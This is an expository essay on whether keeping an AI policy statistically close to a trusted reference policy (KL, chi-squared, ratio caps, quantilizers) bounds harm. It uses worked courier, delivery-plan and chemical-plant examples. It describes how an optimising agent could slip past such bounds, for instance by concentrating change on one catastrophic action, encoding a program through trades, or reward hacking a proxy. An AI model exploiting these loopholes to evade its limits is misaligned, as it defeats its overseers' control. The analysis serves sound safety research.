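# Small action changes with large consequences, and the limits of distance-based safety bounds

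## The safety bound and the objection to it

A distance-based safety bound is a guarantee that an optimised system can do only limited harm so long as its behaviour stays statistically close to behaviour that people already trust. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Developers of language models often use a version of it, penalising a model during training for diverging from the model they started with. Critics object that similar behaviour can have very different consequences. A harmful line of code, order to a stock exchange or sentence to a susceptible listener may barely differ from a harmless one, and a capable agent could search for such actions.

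A parcel company illustrates the general case. Each courier follows a policy, a rule (usually with some randomness in it) for choosing an action in each situation, such as which street to take, how fast to go, or whether to stop at a red light. The way the couriers drove last year is the reference policy, the trusted behaviour from which the company measures any change. Papers on language models often call it the base policy. The company wants satisfied customers and no accidents, but it can easily count minutes per delivery, so it uses minutes as a proxy, the score it optimises in place of what it wants. Last year's records support this choice, because the faster couriers were mostly the better organised ones and customers liked them. The company then starts paying couriers for minutes saved. At first they plan their rounds better. Under more pressure, they throw parcels over fences and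 drive through red lights, and fewer minutes no longer mean better service.

That last stage is extremal Goodhart, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant distinguish it from the milder regressional Goodhart, which they illustrate with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest recruits will tend to be slightly less skilled than their height suggests, and a good statistician can allow for that in advance. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the correlation held. The change can be sharp, which makes it harder to foresee. They add that "typical" outputs avoid the problem.

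### The optimistic argument

If the danger comes from unfamiliar behaviour, one remedy is to keep the agent close to familiar behaviour. People checked the proxy on familiar behaviour and found that it tracked what they wanted and that disasters were rare. An agent that stays close to that behaviour spends nearly all its time where the check still applies, so the permitted distance limits how much it can lose. Michael Cohen and colleagues criticise this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), but they grant that it is a reasonable attempt to avoid catastrophic policies, though it also gives up the best ones.

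In practice, the limit is often a target distance that training steers the model toward. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes the controller that researchers used in 2019 when they first trained language models on human preferences. It raised the weight of the distance penalty when the model drifted past the target and lowered it when the model stayed well short, with a cap on the size of each correction. Some current training code keeps the weight fixed. The main purpose of the penalty was usually to keep the generated text from decaying into gibberish, as it tended to do without one, rather than to ensure safety.

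Some evidence suggests that the method also helps with safety. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways of stopping a model from picking up bad general habits while it learns a narrow skill. A plain penalty on distance, applied to a small set of examples of good conduct, beat more sophisticated methods, though a trade-off between skill and good conduct remained throughout the tests. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning has a mild tendency to find policies near the starting point among the many that solve a new task.

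### Four measures of distance

How strong a guarantee the argument gives depends on the distance measure. Suppose a courier reaches a light as it turns red and either stops or drives through. Let P be the probabilities under the reference policy, where the chance of driving through is 1%, and Q those under the new policy, where it is 5%.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

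TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

The distance here is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04. If the worst possible loss is M, the expected loss can rise by at most M times this distance.

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new policy and measured in units called nats:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x))

For the courier, the KL divergence is 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99), or about 0.041 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2).

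Chi-squared divergence squares the differences and divides them by the old probabilities, so an action that used to be very rare counts heavily:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x)

The χ² divergence is 0.0016/0.01 + 0.0016/0.99, or about 0.16. The average of any quantity can move by at most √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the reference policy.

A likelihood-ratio cap is a limit c on how many times more probable any action may become:

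Q(x)/P(x) ≤ c for every x

The courier's largest ratio is 5. If a cap of c on this ratio covers everything the agent does, expected harm can grow at most c-fold. One way to impose a cap is to have the agent choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of what the reference policy would have done, so that no action becomes more than ten times as probable as it was under that policy.

The measures give different results when the reference policy almost never takes the action in question. Suppose last year's couriers ran one red light in a million, and the new policy runs one in a hundred.

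| Measure | From 1% to 5% | From one in a million to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.041 | 0.082 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.16 | 100 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 5 | 10,000 |

The second change is smaller than the first by total variation distance, but twice as large by KL divergence and about six hundred times as large by chi-squared divergence. Cohen and colleagues defend KL divergence as the safety-conscious choice because it is high when the new policy readily does something that the base policy hardly ever does, even where simpler measures of difference stay small. That is true if the agent takes the action every time, in which case the KL divergence for the one-in-a-million act is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. It is much lower if the agent takes the action only occasionally. The logarithm also shrinks differences in how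 safe the base policy was. If last year's couriers had run red lights once in a billion times instead of once in a million, the KL divergence would rise only from 0.082 to 0.151.

With chi-squared divergence the optimistic argument becomes a theorem. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved it in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their definitions. Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. To see how far this can go, split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. In the worst case the agent has raised its score by inflating the remainder, but the average of the remainder can move only as far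 as the chi-squared divergence allows. With each gain measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation at a divergence of 1. At a divergence of 4, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, but it still limits any loss to a quarter of a standard deviation. The theorem doesn't require detailed knowledge of the true reward, but the correlation must be real and the distance must cover everything the agent does over time. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there.

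### Actions, trajectories and outcomes

That last requirement matters because a policy has several distributions. The action distribution gives the probability of each possible action in one situation, such as a single red light. The trajectory distribution covers whole sequences of situations and actions, such as a month of driving. The outcome distribution covers the resulting effects in the world, such as parcels delivered and people hurt.

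Small distances at each decision can add up to a large distance over many decisions. Suppose a courier meets 1,000 red lights in a month, and the chance of running any one of them rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The total variation distance at each light is below 0.001, but the chance of running at least one light during the month rises from 0.1% to 63%. KL divergence reflects this change if it is summed over all the lights, since 0.0059 nats per light adds up to 5.9 nats for the month.

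If the world responds to the same behaviour in the same way, outcomes are at least as close as the trajectories that produce them, because processing cannot increase distance. In a forum comment on the work of Cohen and colleagues, David Johnston wanted a penalty that would make a model's text look normal whether it was read token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) or in a high-level summary. He thought a penalty measured from the true trusted policy ought to do this automatically, but added that text can look normal without being safe.

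### The objection

The best-known exchange on the subject took place in the comments on "AGI Ruin", a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. The essay lists reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Several depend on the assumption that an AI will have to do something far outside anything it encountered in training. John Schulman disagreed. He co-founded OpenAI and was the lead author of two widely used training methods that limit how far a policy moves in one update. He wrote that developers could raise the stakes gradually, for instance by letting the KL divergence from a known-to-be-safe policy grow in small increments.

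Another participant recast the proposal as a KL budget for each change of policy, and worried that it would work against a random attacker but not an optimising one. Every policy known to be safe may have an unsafe neighbour within a reasonable KL divergence, because the unsafe policies can occupy a small part of the set of all possible policies. The participant accepted that gradual deployment is safer than a sudden leap, but doubted whether it would be available in practice.

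Suppose an agent faces 1,000 decisions, each with an unusual option that the reference policy takes once in a million times. The option is harmless in 999 of them and catastrophic in one. If the agent's total distance from the reference policy is limited to 13.8 nats, it can still make the unusual option certain at one decision. An agent that picks that decision at random causes the catastrophe once in a thousand runs. If the catastrophic option raises the proxy most, an optimising agent causes it every time, even though both agents have moved the same distance. Training does seem to concentrate change this way. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, most of its token-by-token distributions barely change, and large changes at a small number of positions account for much of the improvement.

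The proposal to proceed in small steps has a further weakness if each step is measured from the policy that the last one produced. Under a likelihood-ratio cap of 2, an action's probability can at most double with each step, but after ten steps it can be 1,024 times its starting value. A developer who wants the original guarantee therefore has to compare each new policy with the original one.

Past experience may not answer the objection well, because most of it comes from agents that were not trying to get round the limit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues fitted curves for how a model's real quality rises and then falls as optimisation increases its KL divergence from its starting point. They did not expect the curves to cover adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak to do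 that. They warned that the curves may break down once models are capable enough.

Even so, the commenter claims only that an unsafe neighbour may exist. Whether one does depends on the base rate of harm (the probability of the harmful event under the reference policy) and the size of the budget. With a budget of 0.082 nats for the whole sequence instead of 13.8, the same agent could raise the probability of the catastrophic option to about 1% at most. A 1% limit is a good guarantee against a broken window but plainly a bad one against the loss of a city.

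In a later discussion on the LessWrong forum, a contributor asked how much of the good behaviour of language models depends on limits of this sort. The question came from an old thought experiment in which a wishing machine, asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, blows the building up and hurls her clear. Game-playing systems of the 2010s often found similar solutions, and language models seemed to do so less. The contributor suspected that training in small steps was part of the reason, since it favours actions that have worked before. But such training limits how much updates change the distribution over actions, and the contributor conceded that people really want to limit the change in the distribution over outcomes. One reply held that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence, so a model can still write fluent, ordinary paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating.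 Limiting changes in outcomes is closer to the right aim, but limiting all of them would be too strict. The parcel company changed its pay scheme because it wanted different outcomes, and it needs a limit on the bad ones.

### What "nearly indistinguishable" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "close" loosely. Two policies are close in probability when the total variation distance (TV) between them is small. If an observer sees what the agent did and must guess which of two equally likely policies produced it, the best guess is right with probability ½ + ½TV. At a TV of 0.01 that is 50.5%, hardly better than a coin toss.

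Two actions can also have surface similarity, which is closeness in wording, characters or keystrokes. "The patient may now eat" and "the patient may not eat" differ by one letter, yet in a given case a competent nurse might write the first almost always and the second almost never. The shared letters have no effect on KL divergence. *KL Divergence, Geometric Naturalness, and Optimal Transport*, a post on the mathematics blog Fruit of Preterition, criticizes the use of KL divergence on continuous quantities because one could shuffle all the possible outcomes without changing the result. If an agent switched to the second sentence, its output would look much the same, but it would be very far from its reference policy as measured by KL divergence.

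Two policies can also be close on average over many situations but far apart in one of them. Consider a courier who drives exactly like last year's courier at 999 traffic lights but always runs the thousandth, which last year's courier almost never ran. The total variation distance between the two averages about 0.001 per light, but at the thousandth light it is almost 1.

An accident or experiment cited against distance-based bounds has to be judged by how the two policies were close. If their actions only looked similar, the example does not refute the bounds, because the fatal action may have been a million times less probable under the reference policy, and a limit on probabilities would have counted that as a large change. If the policies were close only on average, the example counts against limits that use averages, and a developer can respond by measuring whole trajectories or capping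 the probability ratio for every action. The objection is harder to answer when whole trajectories stay close in probability and expected harm still rises steeply, which requires a loss so large that even a slight increase in its probability matters.

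## A proposal to limit impact by limiting KL divergence

J Bostock's *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, posted to the LessWrong forum in May 2024, proposes a way to get useful work out of a powerful AI model of unknown safety while limiting its effect on the world. The powerful model runs beside a weaker one that people already trust, something like GPT-4. Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The system blends the two sets of probabilities, staying as close to the powerful model as it can while keeping the blend's KL divergence from the trusted model within a fixed limit. The trusted model's output must be somewhat random. If it always picked the most likely token, every other token would have a probability of zero, and giving any of them even a small probability in the blend would make the KL divergence infinite.

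Bostock's limit applies to each answer as the system produces it, whereas developers use KL penalties in training. The limit therefore holds regardless of what the powerful model has learned.

The proposal was meant to improve on boxing, an older idea that keeps a dangerous AI behind a channel that carries very little information. A doctor who asks which of two drugs to give a patient needs only one bit, but an ordinary answer takes a dozen tokens, which can carry much more. Under a KL budget, the trusted model supplies the ordinary sentences. If it rates the two drugs as equally likely, making the right one certain uses ln 2 (0.69) nats of the budget, or one bit, and the rest of the answer need not use any. Bostock expected the system to fail gracefully if the budget ran out, because the trusted model would carry on alone.

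### Why outcomes cannot move further than actions

The guarantee depends on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If two random signals pass through the same process, the outputs are no easier to tell apart than the signals were.

Suppose last year's couriers handed 90% of parcels to the customer, left 9% with a neighbour and left 1% on the doorstep. A new policy changes these figures to 80%, 15% and 5%. Under either policy, customers complain about 2% of the parcels they receive in person, 10% of those left with a neighbour and 50% of those left on the doorstep. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.063 nats.

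We first compare the action and the outcome together. The probability of a doorstep delivery followed by a complaint was 0.01 × 0.5 last year and is 0.05 × 0.5 now. The ratio is 5, the same as for doorstep deliveries alone, because the 50% chance of a complaint is in both products and cancels. The outcome probability also cancels for every other pair of action and outcome, so the divergence between the combined records is also exactly 0.063 nats.

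Next, discard the actions and keep only the outcomes. The complaint rate rises from 3.2% to 5.6%, a ratio of 1.75. That number is an average of the ratios for the three actions (0.89, 1.67 and 5), weighted by each action's share of last year's complaints. Averaging pulls the extremes towards the middle, and because KL divergence is a convex function, it can only shrink or stay the same when this happens. The outcome distributions are 0.0076 nats apart. In general,

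KL(outcomes) ≤ KL(actions)

The argument also applies to a long interaction if the divergence is measured over the whole trajectory. At each step, the environment's response has the same probability under both policies, given everything that has happened so far, so it cancels from the ratio. Only the probabilities of the agent's actions remain, and the total divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each action.

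This refutes the simplest form of the objection, that a tiny shift in the probabilities of an agent's actions can produce a huge shift in the probabilities of outcomes. One wrong character may well wipe a database, but a policy that always types it is 13.8 nats away from one that types it in one session in a million, regardless of how much damage the character does. The developer also doesn't need to know which characters are dangerous, which is a strength when nobody understands the surrounding systems well.

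The inequality requires the world to respond to both policies by the same rule. Staff may check a system's work less carefully if they hear that it uses a cleverer model, or an attacker may study the new model and write prompts designed for it. In either case, the world's part of the calculation no longer cancels, and outcomes can diverge even if both policies would produce the same text.

### How much harm fits inside the budget

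A small distance between outcome distributions still leaves room for a rare disaster to become much more common. To see how much, sort all outcomes into two groups, harm and no harm. Let q be the base rate of harm and p its probability under the new policy. Sorting is another process that cannot increase the distance, so

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ budget

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the worst case. If the agent's actions determine whether the harm happens, the agent can reach this p exactly by raising the probability of every harmful trajectory by one factor and lowering the probability of every other trajectory by a second factor.

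| Base rate of harm | Worst case at 0.01 nats | Worst case at 0.1 nats | Worst case at 1 nat | Nats needed to make harm certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22% | 6.9 |
| One in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 0.08% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 20.7 |
| One in a trillion | 0.05% | 0.47% | 4.3% | 27.6 |

Even with a budget of 0.01 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become almost 1,600 times more likely. Making the trusted model safer helps surprisingly little. From the first row to the last, the base rate falls by a factor of a billion, but the worst-case probability at 1 nat falls only by a factor of five. For a rare event, the worst-case probability is roughly the budget divided by ln(1/q).

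Bostock found the same thing and called the bounds very weak. Security measures good enough for the weaker model are not guaranteed to hold against the stronger one. Bostock also warned that the probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the budget, while the reward may grow more slowly. For instance, if the proxy score follows a bell curve under the reference policy, a budget of K nats can raise its average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Going from 0.01 nats to 1 nat then multiplies the possible gain by ten, from 0.14 to 1.4 standard deviations, but it multiplies the worst-case probability of a one-in-a-million harm by about sixty.

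A small experiment in the same post showed that the gain also depends on the choice of trusted model. Bostock trained a trusted model to predict an artificial sequence and used reinforcement learning to train a second model to earn a reward between 0 and 5. Bostock then calculated the maximum reward any policy could earn at each distance from the trusted model. This maximum levelled off well below what the second model could earn, because the trusted model confidently predicted answers unrelated to the reward. When an untrained model took the trusted model's place, the maximum rose to the full reward. At small distances, however, the original trusted model gave a higher maximum, and Bostock could not explain why.

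The main objection in the comments concerned the logarithm. Even if the safe model has only a "1 in 1 trillion" chance of stabbing someone in the face, the commenter wrote, the KL penalty for doing it is just the logarithm of a trillion. That is 27.6 nats, which is little by the standards of working systems. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, built one to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. Their trusted model learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text, and the risky one was an ordinary large model that had memorised parts of novels. At each token the system draws from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions,

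blend ∝ trusted^w × risky^(1 − w)

with w just large enough to keep the blend within its budget. They tried budgets of 0.1 to 20 nats per token on texts of up to 200 tokens, which makes 20 to 4,000 nats for a whole text. At the lowest total, a one-in-a-trillion act could still reach a probability of 74%. At every other setting they tried, it could become certain.

The system nevertheless worked well for its purpose. In one pairing, He and colleagues eliminated at least three quarters of the excess copying, and 53% of the claims in the blend's biographies passed fact-checking, compared with 9% for the trusted model alone. A KL limit works well against copying because copied passages are many tokens long. If the trusted model gives each token of a memorised passage a 5% chance, always producing 50 of them in a row takes 150 nats, so under a total limit of 20 nats the passage can appear at most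 14% of the time. A destructive command may be only four or five tokens long, so the same limit may not prevent it.

The commenter proposed instead letting the unknown model choose only among the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the safe model's behaviour. The commenter reasoned that if the safe model never gave a lethal action more than a 1% chance, the unknown model could not take it. That is right when the safe model strongly favours one action. But if it spreads its probability evenly over 200 actions, each has a 0.5% chance and 196 of them remain available, quite possibly including the lethal one. The rule would also allow a harmful plan made up of several steps that are each likely.

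### Capping the ratio instead

Capping the likelihood ratio directly avoids the problem caused by the logarithm in KL divergence. If no trajectory can become more than ten times as probable as before, no outcome can either, because the ratio for an outcome is an average of the ratios for the trajectories that lead to it. The probability of a one-in-a-trillion harm can then rise to at most one in a hundred billion.

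Jessica Taylor worked out the best-known design of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. She was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the actions the reference policy might take by expected score, then picks one at random from the top fraction, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. The reference could be human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. With a fraction of 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the reference, and as the fraction approaches 0 it becomes close to a maximiser.

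Call the fraction f, the reference probabilities P and the quantilizer's probabilities Q. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of f under P, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by f to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero, apart from one on the boundary, which may get a partial share. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/f

Now take any cost that is never negative. Multiply both sides by the cost of each action and add up:

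Σ Q(a) cost(a) ≤ (1/f) Σ P(a) cost(a)

The expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the reference policy, even for costs that nobody has measured or thought of. No other policy can satisfy this bound for every cost and score better on the proxy. A policy that gave some action a probability above P(a)/f would violate the bound for a cost that fell entirely on that action. The best policy therefore gives actions their maximum probability, P(a)/f, starting at the top of the ranking and moving down until the total reaches 1.

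Suppose the parcel company's software picks each day's delivery plan from 10,000 plans that last year's dispatchers were equally likely to make. The proxy is money saved, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £100. One of the plans leads to a crash costing £400,000, so the hidden cost of last year's planning averaged £40 a day. If the crash plan has the best score, a maximiser chooses it every time. A quantilizer that draws from the best tenth chooses it one time in a thousand, for an expected cost of £400.

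The KL divergence of this quantilizer from last year's planning is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent with the same KL limit but no cap could choose the crash plan 32% of the time, at an expected cost of about £127,000. The cap costs the company little, because the best tenth of plans save £175 a day on average, and no policy within the same KL limit could save more than about £215.

Still, the guarantee isn't necessarily good enough. The table compares fractions by subtracting the largest possible hidden cost from the average saving.

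| Plans the software draws from | Average saving per day | Hidden cost at most | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, as last year | £0 | £40 | −£40 |
| Best half | £80 | £80 | £0 |
| Best quarter | £127 | £160 | −£33 |
| Best tenth | £175 | £400 | −£225 |
| Best hundredth | £267 | £4,000 | −£3,733 |

With a hidden cost of £40 a day, the company should draw from about the best half. If the hidden cost were £4, drawing from the best tenth would guarantee £135, more than any other row. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on the hidden cost, which the company may not know.

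One critic of quantilizers argued that drawing from the best tenth is about as powerful as perfectly optimising a plan that must fit into 3.3 bits, and that boxing had already proved unsatisfactory. The comparison is fair, but how much it counts against quantilizers depends on the reference policy. When the reference is careful human conduct, 3.3 bits are only enough to choose among things careful people might do.

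### Hidden benefits and three experiments

The proof needs costs that are never negative, and this assumption matters more than it seems to. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, split true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that may be good or bad. Let k be the average hidden loss under the reference policy and c the largest hidden benefit that any action can have. Then

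true performance ≥ proxy score − k/f − c(1 − f)/f

If a delivery plan can bring up to £100 of goodwill that the proxy leaves out, the guaranteed result for the best tenth of plans falls by another £900. Last year's average of £40 might then be what remained after goodwill offset much larger losses, and the quantilizer could pick plans with those losses but without the goodwill. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

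Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies, using recordings of people as the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in every task. A car that had to reach a finish line quickly was rewarded for being far to the right, and it stayed on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot that was meant to travel was rewarded for leaning forward, and it leaned forward and fell. A pinball player ran up its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

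The quantilizers did better than these optimisers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, the robot did substantially better when it learned from the best 1% of recordings, but hardly better with larger fractions. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem, but it was not the task on which quantilizers did best.

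Part of the explanation may be that the theorem describes an exact quantilizer, whereas Carey trained neural networks to approximate one from a limited set of recordings. For example, the best 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The experiments support the claim that staying near human behaviour prevents the worst exploitation of a proxy, but are weak evidence that quantilizing does much better than imitation.

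LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, last edited in December 2024, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Ratio caps in general have since become quite practical. He and colleagues also built a version of their system that limits the worst-case ratio instead of the average, and it produced more fluent but less accurate text for the same protection. With a total budget of 20 nats, this version would let the probability of a one-in-a-trillion act rise to at most about one in 2,000, while the KL version would let it rise to 74%.

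### Finding out the base rate

A cap limits the probability of harm to a multiple of its base rate, so a developer has to know that rate, and rare harms are hard to measure. If a trusted policy has run N times without causing a certain harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the base rate is below about 3/N. After a million such runs, the rate could still be about three in a million, and a cap of 1,000 would then allow a probability of up to about 0.3%.

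*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the cap from measured harm. The method uses records of a safe policy's actions and the loss each one caused. For each possible cap, it reweights the recorded losses by how much more or less often the capped policy would take those actions, and adds an allowance for the worst possible loss on the next, unseen case. It begins with the strictest cap and loosens it until the estimate exceeds the risk the user has agreed to accept. This search avoids the problem with testing many policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe, which tends to select a policy whose risk the data happen to understate. The expected loss stays within the accepted risk plus a margin, which is small if replacing a single record would barely change the chosen cap.

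In one test, a small language model proposed sequences that stood in for biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the task. The cap kept this failure rate under control, and moderate caps slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The method suits failures that are common and do little harm. It needs a known upper limit on the loss, and it needs many records when the accepted risk is tiny, because it includes an allowance for the unseen case. With n records of equal weight, the allowance is the worst loss divided by n + 1. To keep the expected loss below a millionth of the worst loss, a developer needs about a million records before loosening the cap at all. Prinster and colleagues also point out that their guarantee is an average over situations and is less informative about any particular decision.

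Developers can find rare behaviour more efficiently than by waiting for it to appear. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, has described a method that exaggerates the difference between a model before and after a round of training, so that behaviour that normally appears once in a million samples shows up in far fewer. This is a good way to discover that a behaviour exists, but developers still have to estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the exaggerated model produces it at a different rate.

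### Caps that multiply over steps

A single cap also has to cover everything the agent does, because separate caps multiply. Taylor showed this with two independent games. If an agent draws from the best eighth of moves in each game separately, a pair of moves can become 64 times as probable as under the reference policy. If it draws from the best eighth of all pairs instead, a pair can become at most 8 times as probable.

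The difference becomes extreme with more steps. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as the reference policy. No decision can be more than twice as probable as it is under that policy. Unknown to the designers, another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. The agent could therefore write a dangerous program through its trades without exceeding a cap of 2 on the probability ratio. A limit on the KL divergence of the whole trajectory would easily rule this out, since a fixed sequence of a million trades is about 693,000 nats from random trading.

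But a limit on the whole trajectory also reduces what an agent can gain through honest work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent decisions and its score is the sum of the results. If it draws from the best tenth of options at each decision, its average gain is 1.75 standard deviations per decision, but expected harm is capped only at 10^1000 times its original level, which offers no protection. If it draws from the best tenth of complete trajectories, expected harm can grow at most tenfold, but the gain falls to 0.056 standard deviations per decision, about 3% of what it was. This percentage shrinks as the task gets longer, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions.

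## Rewards and losses with heavy tails

A limit on KL divergence keeps rare events from becoming common, but expected harm also depends on how bad those events are. If losses have a ceiling, a small change in probability can add only a limited amount of expected harm, but some losses have no practical ceiling, and for those the guarantee can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches that average within the limit.

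A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Wealth is heavy-tailed because a few people own a million times the average, while human height is light-tailed because nobody is even twice as tall as average. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(at) × P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every a above zero.

### How the average escapes

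Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant, and X is the damage from a day's wear, leaks and accidents, in thousands of pounds. Under the reference policy, the probability that X exceeds t is t^−3 for every t above 1. The average damage is then 1.5, or £1,500 a day.

Now choose a high threshold t. Multiply the probability of every result above t by the same factor, so that together they have a probability of 10/t, and shrink all the other probabilities slightly to make room. With t at 10,000 (£10 million), the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. Days above the threshold cost 1.5t on average, or £15 million. They therefore add 0.001 × 15,000 = 15 to the mean, and the expected damage rises from £1,500 to about £16,500 a day. The KL divergence is

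0.001 × ln(1,000,000,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance of exceeding t, after | Rise in the mean | KL divergence, in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10^4 |
| 10,000 | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10^6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−18 | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10^8 |

The rarest disaster uses the least of the budget. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew. From the second row to the third, the disasters become a hundred times larger, so a hundredth of the probability gives the same average, while the logarithm grows only from 20.7 to 29.9.

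The proof of Theorem 1 follows the same steps. If results above t get a total probability of c/t, they add at least c to the mean, because each is larger than t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed quantity, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the gain remains.

Theorem 2 covers light tails, where a KL limit does work. If X is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence means a bounded average, and the average returns to its old value as the divergence goes to zero. For instance, if the plant's damage followed an exponential distribution with the same mean of 1.5, a budget of 0.02 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.32, and a budget of 0.0003 nats by at most 0.04. The difference comes from the standard inequality behind such bounds, which holds for any a above zero:

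new mean ≤ (KL + ln(average of e^(aX) under the reference policy)) / a

For a heavy-tailed X the average of e^(aX) is infinite for every a, so the inequality gives no limit at all.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes by adding one token at a time, and its reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore raise the probability of every text that scores above t by the same factor, and work out the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the two distributions of texts is no larger than that between the two distributions of scores.

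Suppose the score is the sum of true utility and an error, and the error is heavy-tailed but the utility is not. Some policies with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy then have enormous scores (Theorem 3), but their true utility is about the same as the reference policy's (Theorem 2). Kwa et al. call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 4 shows that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. Under a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the probability of each option by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Because the score is the sum of utility and error, this factor splits into a utility factor multiplied by an error factor. If utility and error are independent, utility gets the same boost as it would if it were the whole score.

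### The bound that survives

While the KL divergence in the table shrinks towards zero, the chi-squared divergence grows from ten thousand to a hundred million. A limit on chi-squared divergence would therefore exclude all three policies. To see why it works in general, write the change in the mean as

Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) (x − μ)

where P is the reference distribution, Q the new one and μ the old mean. Split each term into (Q − P)/√P and √P(x − μ), and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The squares of the first factors add up to the chi-squared divergence and those of the second to the variance, so

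change in mean ≤ (standard deviation under P) × √χ²

The plant's daily damage has a standard deviation of £870. An agent needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300 to raise expected damage by £15,000 a day. If the divergence is limited to 1, expected damage can rise by at most £870 a day.

Learning theorists have also replaced KL divergence with chi-squared divergence to bound a trained model's loss on new data. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes such bounds, which hold for heavy-tailed losses as long as the variance is finite.

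But some heavy-tailed losses have infinite variance. If the probability of the loss exceeding t were t^−1.5, the mean would still be finite, but the construction above would drive the chi-squared divergence to zero along with the KL divergence. A likelihood-ratio cap would still limit the expected loss.

### What the theorem does not show

The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because in the standard case nothing terrible happens. If true utility is light-tailed in both directions, a policy at small KL divergence from the reference policy ends up with utility close to the reference policy's. A chatbot might answer almost every question as it did before and occasionally produce a string that its scoring system greatly overrates. The developer has wasted the training, but the users are hardly worse off. A small KL divergence permits a catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if the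 harm itself is heavy-tailed, as it is at the chemical plant. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post from May 2024 that presents the same theorems, notes that heavy-tailed utility "could even go to minus infinity".

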